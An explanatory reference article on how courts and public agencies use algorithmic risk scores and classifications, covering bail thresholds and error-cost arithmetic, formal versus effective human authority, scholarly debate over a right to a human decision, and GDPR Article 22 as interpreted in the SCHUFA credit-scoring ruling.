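# Human decision authority over automated prediction and classification in legal and administrative decisions

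## Prediction, classification and decision

Courts, welfare agencies, police forces and other public bodies use software to predict what a person will do or to classify their case. An American judge ruling on bail may see a score for the risk that the defendant will not return for trial. A benefits office may work from a list of claims that software has flagged for checking. In most of these settings, the law gives the decision to an official, and the software informs that decision. How much the official still decides in practice varies widely from place to place. It depends partly on factors the law seldom mentions, such as the size of the caseload and choices the software's developers made years earlier.

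A prediction is an estimate, often a probability, of something not yet known about a person or case. A classification assigns the person or case to a category, such as "high risk". Some systems do neither and only calculate an amount of money from rules. A system's output is the score, label, recommendation or sum it gives the official. A decision is the act that settles what will be done to or for a person, and someone must answer for it.

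Writers on the subject do not always distinguish an algorithm's output from a decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, used "decision" for whatever an algorithm produces. This usage is convenient for discussing discrimination, since many of the risks are similar whether or not a person considers the score before it takes effect. But it obscures the difference between output and decision, which is needed to analyse who holds authority.

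### From data to an official's act

After an arrest, a judge may have to decide whether to release the defendant or detain them until trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, gives a notation for this process. *Y* is the outcome of interest, such as whether the defendant fails to appear in court. The software computes a prediction *f*(*X*) from recorded facts *X*, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge also makes a prediction, *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is information missing from the database, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The order to release or detain is a separate step in this scheme, because a judge may also weigh deterrence or retribution, which are not estimates of *Y*.

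Before a case reaches the judge, other people have already made several choices, including the choice of *Y*. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, calls *Y* the target variable and the categories of its values the class labels. Choosing a target is easy for a spam filter, because people roughly agree on what spam is, but hard for software that looks for good employees. If the developers define a good employee as one who is rarely late, they disadvantage people who live far from the workplace, who may be poorer and more often immigrants. The choice is also hard for bail, where the target could be failure to appear, rearrest or a new conviction. Rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does.

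Developers then decide how the instrument will calculate its result. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American pretrial instrument, uses nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A court that adopts such an instrument also adopts these choices. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an organisation that starts to use AI rarely itself makes all the relevant decisions about the system.

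A predictive model produces a probability, such as 65%. To turn it into "high risk" or "low risk", someone must set a threshold, the score above which one action follows rather than another. A lower threshold correctly flags more people who would fail, but also wrongly flags more who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance should count as high, and whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others. They call this choice normative rather than empirical, so no amount of data can settle it. A policy may then attach a recommendation to the label, such as detention for high-risk defendants. This is another choice, since a court could also respond to high risk with supervised release. The defendant's legal position changes only when the judge issues an order.

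### A worked bail example

The threshold can be put in exact terms. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant will fail to appear if released. Suppose that wrongly detaining someone, a person who would have come back, costs *D*, that wrongly releasing someone costs *R*, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pR*. Detention has the lower expected cost when

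(1 − *p*)*D* < *pR*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

Only the ratio of the harms from the two errors matters. For example, among a hundred defendants who all have a score of 0.2, twenty would fail to appear and eighty would appear.

| Weighting | Threshold | Cost of releasing all 100 | Cost of detaining all 100 | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = *D* | 0.5 | 20*D* | 80*D* | Release |
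| *R* = 4*D* | 0.2 | 80*D* | 80*D* | Equal |
| *R* = 9*D* | 0.1 | 180*D* | 80*D* | Detention |

A prediction does not settle the case. Two judges can accept the same score, agree on every fact about the defendant and still issue opposite orders without either having misread anything.

The judge who uses the nine-to-one weighting detains a hundred people although eighty of them would have come back. This is consistent with the weighting. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of the rule and notes that it can be optimal to act as if one class is true when another is more probable. It gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The bank, however, can count both kinds of error as its own financial losses. In bail, the cost *D* falls mainly on the detainee and the cost *R* on the court and the public,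 and there is no agreed rate for converting one into the other.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio *R*/*D* from a threshold *t*, since *R*/*D* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. If the label "high risk" is meant to trigger detention and starts at 20%, whoever set that threshold has in effect decided that a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention. At 45%, the ratio is about 1.2. The designers may never have considered the ratio, and a judge who sees only the label cannot tell what ratio it implies.

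One of two questionable assumptions is that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan warns that analysts can easily measure costs from inconsistent baselines, and finds this error in a published set of loan data. In bail, detention costs money and deprives a person of liberty even when that person would have absconded. If detaining such a person costs *K*, the threshold becomes *D* / (*D* + *R* − *K*). When *R* equals *D* and *K* is half of *D*, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. When *R* is nine times *D* and *K* is still half of *D*, it rises only from 0.1 to about 0.105.

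The other assumption is that the scores are calibrated, meaning that of every 100 released defendants who score 0.2, about 20 fail to appear. Suppose developers built the instrument in a county where 30% of released defendants fail to appear, and a court uses it in a county where 15% do. Elkan proves that when only the base rate has changed, one can correct a probability by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. This lowers the 0.2 to about 0.09, which is below even the stricter threshold in the table, so both judges should now release the defendant. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A more common measure is the "area under the curve", which shows how well an instrument ranks people across all possible thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. An instrument can rank defendants fairly well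 even when all its probabilities are too high. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73.

### Three arrangements

How much the threshold matters to the person affected depends on where the output sits in the procedure, and there are three common arrangements.

In some procedures the system advises, and an official sees every case along with the system's output and decides each one. The PSA works this way, as did the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. The tool graded suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that officers frequently followed the grade, but it relies on observers' accounts and gives no count.

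In other arrangements, the system selects cases for attention. A British medical school with far more applicants than places did something close to this in the 1980s, when it used a program to help sort applications. The program reproduced the pattern of earlier admissions, which Zuiderveen Borgesius says had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. Police forces do something similar when they use predictions to choose where to patrol. Under this arrangement, even an official who has complete freedom to decide the cases she receives can't decide those the system leaves out. The selection also affects later records. If the police watch a neighbourhood with average crime more closely than others, they will register more crime there, and the next prediction will use that figure.

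In the third arrangement, the system determines the result. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands changed its handling of ordinary speeding. Before 1990, a police officer stopped the car and might let the driver off with a warning. An unpaid ticket went to a prosecutor and then perhaps to a judge, each of whom could consider the circumstances. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central agency's computer issues the fine without human intervention. A prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals. A driver who could show that a road sign was missing might previously have had the fine reduced, but the new law did not allow this.

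Some legal rules treat fully and partly automated decisions differently, and courts have had to rule on whether an advisory output can itself count as the decision. In practice there is no sharp line between the two, because a system that formally only advises an official may determine the result when the official has no real means of disagreeing.

### Formal and effective authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions. This reference calls the first formal authority, meaning the legal power to make the decision. It calls the second effective authority, meaning the power, information and time to reach a different result from the automated output.

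In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with the right to decide learns enough about a matter with probability *E*, and the effort this takes rises steeply with *E*. A subordinate learns enough with probability *e* and proposes the option he prefers. An informed superior picks her own best option. An uninformed one approves the proposal, since she would risk choosing something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore determines the result with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the superior can properly examine one matter in ten and always has a proposal in front of her, the subordinate determines nine results in ten, although she signs all of them. Overload and urgency both lower *E*. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the document is finished and then have little choice but to accept it.

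The model applies fairly well to software, with one adjustment. A program has no preferences, so the target and threshold its designers chose take the place of a subordinate's preferences. An official who approves outputs unread loses little if the designers shared her aims, but a good deal otherwise.

Approval of this kind is reasonable given how little the superior knows. It differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Experiments have tried to measure the strength of this bias. More time and better files should help an official who is merely uninformed, but may do little for one who has the contrary evidence in front of her and passes over it. The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding an output, meaning departing from it, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to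 have been right or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

Public offices were short of time well before they had computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal directly with the public, Lipsky (1980) argues that such officials have more cases than they can treat properly and must act before they can consider whether further inquiry would be worthwhile. They develop short cuts to get through the work. Lipsky cites an observer of one court that handled 72% of its cases in a minute or less, and mentions judges who informally left sentencing to probation officers. He did not expect extra staff to solve the problem, because demand for public services tends to grow until it absorbs the new supply. A predictive score gives such officials a short cut that they do not have to develop themselves.

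Busy officials do not always follow procedure. Lipsky also describes the Boston Housing Authority, which in 1968 adopted a rule meant to stop staff from steering tenants to particular projects. Staff stretched the exceptions and tipped off applicants they favoured. The heavy workload made it hard for anyone to check on them, which weakened managers' control too.

Computers later removed much of the room for such manoeuvres. Bovens and Zouridis trace the change in the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once had great latitude, and the head of the department could refuse a student whom he had seen arrive by car. In the mid-1960s the office began to install computers, at first to store information and print letters. Automating each step required standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but they could do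 little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. They had lost most of their effective authority before a 1986 statute laid down the assessment in detail. Under the new agency, staff typed in the forms, the computer produced the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, the discretion that officials lost moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who must decide what a vague term in a statute means before they can write it into code. The designers of the grants system adopted one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. A misreading in the software affects every applicant at once, not just the files of one caseworker. Bovens and Zouridis studied two Dutch agencies that handled cases in bulk under if-then rules, and they leave open whether discretion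 would shift in the same way in teaching, nursing or policing. Neither agency's system, as they describe it, made predictions. The designers of a predictive system must also choose its target and threshold.

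## Arguments about whether a person must decide

Legal scholars disagree about whether shifting authority from officials to software, as happened in the Dutch grants office, wrongs the people whose cases are being decided. Some hold that certain decisions must stay with a person even if software makes fewer mistakes. Others hold that the state owes people a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

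Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people choose a system's target, training data and settings, so almost every machine decision would already satisfy a right to human involvement at some stage. He concludes that the right must require a person to exercise judgment after the system has classified the particular individual. He also limits the dispute to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data, such as bail, sentencing and welfare eligibility. This excludes most questions that courts settle at trial.

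### Notice and a hearing

The US Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of liberty or property. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automation weakens the two main procedures, notice and a hearing. Adequate notice tells people what the agency will decide, what evidence it has and how it reaches its decisions.

Citron gives the example of a woman in Colorado who receives food stamps and is staying with her sister. Under federal law, a person can count as homeless while staying in someone else's home for up to 90 days. The caseworker must enter the woman's living situation in the state's benefits system and also answer whether she is a "beggar", a question that neither federal nor state policy requires. The system classifies her as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result. The woman can't tell whether the caseworker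 misdescribed her stay, whether the programmers wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives, or whether the "beggar" answer counted against her. She needs a hearing if the caseworker got a fact wrong, but if the programmers invented a rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on it first. Citron reports that the programmers had changed more than nine hundred rules while writing the system.

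A hearing may not help a person who challenges an automated decision much. Citron expects hearing officers to presume that the computer is right, and the rules on bias disqualify an officer for a personal connection to a party but not for excessive trust in software. An expert could explain the code, but courts would probably refuse to require one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the individual's interest and the likely benefit of an extra procedure against the government's interests, including cost.

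Citron objects that applying this test to a single case weighs the whole cost of the expert against almost none of the benefit. The Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for pupils facing short suspensions, reasoning that schools would bear the expense with every suspension, but a software error needs correcting only once. Suppose an expert costs $30,000 and an error in the code costs each claimant $1,500. The expense is hard to justify for one claimant, but if the error affects 400 claimants, correcting it is worth $600,000.

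This is a strong argument for giving people something to contest and someone competent to hear them, but it does not establish that a person must make the original decision. Citron's own remedy is closer to quality control of the software than to a return to manual processing. Her Colorado example also concerns a system that applied rules, so a court could compare the code with the statute. A court cannot check a predictive score this way, because no statute specifies how much a missed court date should add to it.

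### Whether human review removes errors

Huq discusses a case much like Citron's, from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the refusal was troubling but denies that it supports a general right to human review. He argues that reviewers miss some errors and add others, and that some people will appeal without a good case. He calls these undeserving appellants "Elizabeth Taylors", and expects wealth and education to be better predictors than merit of who appeals. In his essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents winning higher marks for children whose low marks were correct.

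Some simple arithmetic shows what this objection depends on. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer looks at every refusal. If she reverses 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, she removes 60 errors and adds 45. If she reverses 10% of the right ones, she adds 90, and the total rises from 100 errors to 130. In general, let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the chance that she reverses a wrong refusal and *f* the chance that she reverses a right one. Review reduces errors only when

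*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If *e* is 0.1, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one, and the required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate.

Appeals can make it easier for human review to reduce errors if wrongly refused claimants appeal more often than rightly refused ones. Suppose an automated system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal but only a tenth of the others do. The reviewer then sees 50 wrong refusals and 90 right ones. If she reverses 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones, she removes 30 errors and adds 9. If half of both groups appeal, she still removes 30 errors but adds 45. Researchers could measure all of these quantities in an agency, at least where they can later establish who was entitled to what.

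Huq's own evidence is more indirect. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges back some discretion, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. But a difference between two sentences does not show that either is wrong unless one knows what the sentence should have been, and Huq concedes that disparity alone does not prove a flaw. He also cites more relevant studies, in which probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

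The arithmetic also gives wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equal weight. As in the bail example, how much weight each deserves is a moral question that data cannot settle. If leaving an entitled family without support is twice as bad as paying a family that does not qualify, the reviewer who removes 60 wrongful refusals and adds 90 wrongful grants does more good than harm. Huq rightly insists that wrongful grants have victims too, since the money could have gone to someone in need.

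He also replies that where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as a numerical speed limit does, a reviewer does not need the unexpected facts a person may want to raise. He adds that where appeals show that a system lacks an important fact, the agency should add it to the data instead of correcting files one at a time. That would help later claimants, but the person already refused still needs a remedy, and the agency may learn of the problem through her complaint. Citron's point about costs also supports repairing the system. The two writers differ mainly on whether the individual has a right to start that repair.

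### Each case on its own merits

Another argument for human judgment rests on individual justice rather than error rates. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) examines this idea, which requires an official to assess a case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones, and argues that only human judgment can serve it. A predictive model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded facts, so someone still has to ask whether this person differs from the people the model learned from in a relevant way that nobody recorded. Developers can add more variables, but the same question arises about whatever they leave out. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes the related complaint that courts which rely on predictive algorithms replace a careful account of one person with insights about a population.

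Huq replies that people generalise too. A judge moved by a defendant's remorse draws on what remorse has meant in other defendants. A program can also use facts about the individual as well as statistics. The law already accepts some rules, such as compulsory seat belt use, that rest on population-wide evidence.

He thinks the objection is stronger when the state has to establish what someone did, and he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour. Statistical evidence of guilt is like the owner's belief, because it would have been the same whatever the accused had done. If the state punishes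 people on such evidence, they gain nothing by behaving well, and the law loses its deterrent effect.

Huq then sets the point aside, because deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's, and because most government systems predict the future. The first reason is incomplete, because a person whom the state blames on evidence that took no account of her conduct has a complaint of her own, whether or not deterrence suffers. The second reason is stronger, though it may not matter much to a defendant jailed because of a prediction.

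Binns's claim is about what justice requires, so studies of accuracy cannot refute it. Whether officials actually provide individual justice is a factual question, and the hurried court in Lipsky's book could have provided very little. An office that examines some files closely and approves the rest with little scrutiny also creates a new inequality between people who receive attention and those who do not.

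### Judgment by someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that whoever judges a person should be someone who could one day be in that person's position. They say, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be accused before a similar jury, and they see this as a form of self-rule, in which citizens bind themselves by the judgments they give. They do not claim that juries arose for this reason.

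In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call role-reversibility a deontic reason for a person to decide, meaning one that does not depend on consequences. It would hold even if machines became better by every utilitarian measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

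Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the best answer to the role-reversibility argument in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that democracy needs role-reversibility when humans judge, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might meet in other ways. For instance, if the purpose is to restrain judges who would never suffer from their own harshness, a judge with no interests to protect may not need that restraint. Anyone who rejects his argument has to claim that being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, which many people believe but which is hard to prove to someone who doesn't.

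The argument also fits juries better than it fits most officials in this field. A benefits manager on a secure salary could in theory end up claiming food stamps, but she has little reason to think about that possibility.

Huq objects that mercy is inherently discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. This is true of receiving mercy, but a defendant might still be entitled to a hearing before someone with the power to show it, just as a prisoner may have a right to apply for parole without a right to be released.

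### Accuracy as the measure

In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool to locate defective water pipes and went back to having people choose where to dig. According to Huq, the share of digs that found a defective pipe then fell sharply. Accuracy is a good measure for this work because everyone agrees on what a defective pipe is, and digging it up shows whether the prediction was right. It is a less suitable measure in bail court, where people disagree about what counts as a bad outcome and detaining a defendant doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

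Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, argue that critics compare software with an ideal that no government has ever met. They say human decision-making is itself algorithmic, both in the brain and in the procedures of courts and legislatures, and is arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital algorithms. They want officials to decide case by case whether machine learning suits the task and would demonstrably improve on current practice.

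Comparing automated systems with existing practice is fair, and much writing on the subject omits it. But existing practice is often bad because offices are short of staff, and an agency that compares a new system only with its own overworked officials will not learn what the same money would have achieved if spent on people. An applicant can also escape some caseworkers' mistakes by reapplying, but reapplying does not help when the mistake is a misread rule written into the program. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the more basic objection that automated systems rely on what an agency can count and leave out what it cannot, which changes the nature of the decision. If so, the system and the official are making different kinds of decision, and a single error rate cannot rank them.

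In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues challenge the promised accuracy of what they call predictive optimization, which is using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources and closely examined eight applications against seven objections. Three of the objections are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that the predicted outcome may be a poor substitute for what the agency cares about, and that many social outcomes cannot be predicted well. The researchers also argue that giving people a real opportunity to contest the result uses up much of the promised saving.

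The first objection is the most important here. Suppose a defendant has a high score for missing court because she has no car. A bus ticket might get her to the hearing. Even an accurate score only estimates how likely she is to miss court if released in the usual way. It does not compare giving her a ticket with detaining her. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that developers design such systems to solve prediction problems, but an agency that adopts one is changing a policy and needs to know what effects the change will have.

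Wang and colleagues softened their thesis between versions. In their draft of February 2023, they called these systems presumptively illegitimate. In the published article, they say that the problems cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". The later claim is easier to test, because one can check whether the systems deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. Coglianese and Lai would answer that a flawed tool may still perform better than the officials it replaces. But they too want proof of improvement first, so the two papers are closer in practice than their titles suggest. The objections also do not establish that a person must decide, since a lottery or a simple published rule would avoid several of them without any official judging individual cases.

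To test some of this, Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose that an agency reserve a random set of cases for manual decision and compare the results with the system's. Because the cases are assigned at random, a difference in results cannot be due to one side having easier cases. The comparison still cannot show which decision was right when the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a court detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether she would have returned to court. To support his view that machines often make fewer errors, Huq cites bail research by Kleinberg and co-authors and a study of domestic violence cases. The latter estimated that machine forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. Both estimate what would have happened if judges had followed a machine.

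No result would change some writers' views. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. Someone who takes this view can accept all the figures in Huq's article and still reject his conclusion.

### Whether a system can give reasons

Huq does not think the demand for reasons favours people over machines. Officials often give none. The Supreme Court declines to hear appeals without explanation, and trial judges reject objections to evidence with a single word. Human minds are also opaque, and a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. In a machine decision, Huq says, people supplied the reasons earlier, when they chose what the system should predict and which data it should use. Reasons fixed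 in advance apply to everyone and are hard to manipulate against someone an official dislikes.

"Reasons" can mean different things in this argument. A legislature can explain why courts should consider the risk of flight at all, and software can show that two missed court dates raised a defendant's score. If the defendant replies that she was in hospital on both dates, someone, or some earlier rule, must determine whether the excuse counts. A printout of how much each missed date added to the score does not address that question. Designers can provide for hospital stays if they think of them, but they cannot provide for every excuse, and the demand for a human decision is strongest for those they did not foresee.

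Huq concedes that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. He also concedes that human discretion can help the law develop, because a program needs a fully specified goal and a legislature may have good grounds for leaving one open. Yet he counts bail among the tasks that machines could take over, which makes sense only if a bail decision is purely a prediction. It also depends on how one weighs wrongful detention against wrongful release. Huq could answer that lawmakers may settle this openly when they set the threshold. Humans whom voters can remove would then be making the judgment, but they would make it before anyone had met the defendant.

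He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. By "well-calibrated" he means more than statistical calibration. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves the conditions on due process, privacy and equality for later work. This minimum is weak because industry standards may be low and a claimant would find it hard to show that the training data were flawed. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets him as favouring a right to better decisions by either humans or machines, which leaves open who will judge what is better.

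He also disputes that people find more dignity in a human decision. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and a machine would spare her that. He mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. But they had chosen to use the chatbot, and it had no power over their benefits. Researchers could ask claimants who have experienced both human and machine decisions which they prefer, but the answers would not settle what the state owes to someone who wants a hearing and expects to lose.

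### Whether responsibility needs a person

If someone must answer for every decision, it has to be a person or an institution made up of people, because a program cannot resign or be usefully punished by a court. This does not mean that a person must decide each case. A minister can answer for a system of automatic speeding fines as she does for other policies. The argument for making an official responsible for each case is that she can correct a wrong decision in that case, which is true only if she has effective authority.

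Requiring a person to decide can make things worse when she has no real control over the result. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, although she had little control over what the system did. Elish drew the idea from accidents such as Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Evidence from welfare offices is needed to show whether the same thing happens there, but the conditions are easy to recognise. An official who signs files she has no time to examine is formally responsible for results she did not determine. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises laws that rely on such officials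 as a safeguard.

Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Even when an official exercises excellent judgment, the person affected may have no chance to question or change what is happening to her.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking one official to do several jobs. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) warn lawmakers not to assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. They distinguish nine roles the person might play and want lawmakers to specify which they intend. Five of these roles bear directly on the arguments above. Evidence can settle some, but not all, of the questions each role raises.

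| Role | What the person is there for | What evidence could show | What remains a moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Whether review reduces errors | How to weigh one kind of error against another |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | Whether the stated reasons match what produced the result | Whether a decision without them is legitimate |
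| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the person affected | How people experience each procedure | What respect requires |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame | Whether she could have changed the result | Who ought to bear it |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Whether the state acts more slowly or less often | Whether it should |

The other four are to take over when the system fails, to stand in for human values, to help people deal with the system, and to keep a human in a job.

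An official's roles of correcting errors and respecting people's dignity need different working conditions and can conflict. To correct errors, she should concentrate on the few files where the system is probably wrong. Respecting dignity requires her to listen to everyone who asks, including the many whose result will not change. If the agency judges her only by the number of errors she corrects, it will conclude that most of those conversations were a waste of time.

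## Rulings on when an automated output counts as the decision

Several legal systems restrict fully automated decisions. Their courts and regulators have had to determine which decisions qualify, including in cases where an employee or official handles the output before it affects anyone.

### Article 22 and token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing may include profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work or whether they will pay.

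The European data protection authorities' joint guidelines on the article give examples of such effects. Refusing someone housing benefit or entry to a country has a legal effect. Rejecting a university applicant may not change her legal rights, but can still affect her seriously enough to count. Most targeted advertising does not affect people that seriously, although repeatedly targeting someone in financial difficulty with adverts for expensive loans might.

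Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may decide by automated means alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Public bodies rely mainly on legal authorisation, because a benefits office, for example, rarely has a contract with a claimant, and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

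The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, but under the guidelines an agency cannot avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every output. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a person reviews what is in effect a recommendation and takes other factors into account, the article does not apply. Organisations should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

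This test is nearly one of effective authority, but it leaves out time. An official may have the authority, competence and data but be unable to use them with only two minutes for each file. The test is also hard to apply to a qualified officer who spends half an hour on every file and never overrides the output in a year. She may agree with it on the merits or may have stopped looking for mistakes, and an inspector who knows only her agreement rate cannot tell which.

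### SCHUFA

According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, companies generally assumed until 2023 that having a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22. The case ended that assumption. It concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that uses statistical methods to score how likely people are to meet their financial commitments and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses.

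A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

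OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA's position had some basis. If 85.96% was the probability that OQ would repay, that figure would lead to a refusal only if the lender required a higher one. In the terms used for bail, SCHUFA made the prediction and the lender chose the threshold.

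The court gave its judgment on 7 December 2023. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect people as well as acts that change their legal position, and according to an explanatory passage in the regulation, a decision may include a "measure". The result of a credit calculation could therefore be a decision. Automation was not in dispute, because SCHUFA's calculation was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.

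To establish the effect on OQ, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role. The judges held that a credit agency makes an automated individual decision when it automatically produces such a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Genicot finds the order of this reasoning curious, because whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant seems to bear on whether it is a decision, but the judges treated it as a question of effects.

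The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection that would let two companies divide the work so that neither had to explain the result. Someone subject to a solely automated decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever makes it. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the lender generally would not have it.

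The ruling allows credit scores of this kind only if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible basis for an exception was a German provision on scoring. It doubted that the provision was sufficient, because it regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The EU court left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The EU court also did not settle whether the bank, where an employee had formally refused the loan, had itself made a solely automated decision.

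The court's reading of "suitable measures" in Article 22 matters more to public bodies than to banks. The article requires only such measures where a statute authorises the automation, but the court held that they must include the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 expressly grants the same three rights where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent.

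### How strongly is "strongly"?

The court did not say how often a refusal must follow a low score. Its test concerns what happens to applicants with low scores, not how often the lender's result matches the score overall. Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 applications and that 200 of the applicants score below its threshold. It refuses 196 of these, and it refuses 200 of the other 800 for reasons of its own, such as a low income. Its result matches the score in 796 cases, or about 80%, which suggests a fair amount of independence. But the bank departs from the score almost entirely in cases above the threshold, and an applicant below it has a 98% chance of refusal. An agency that wants to know whether the ruling affects it should check the outcomes for the people its system scores badly.

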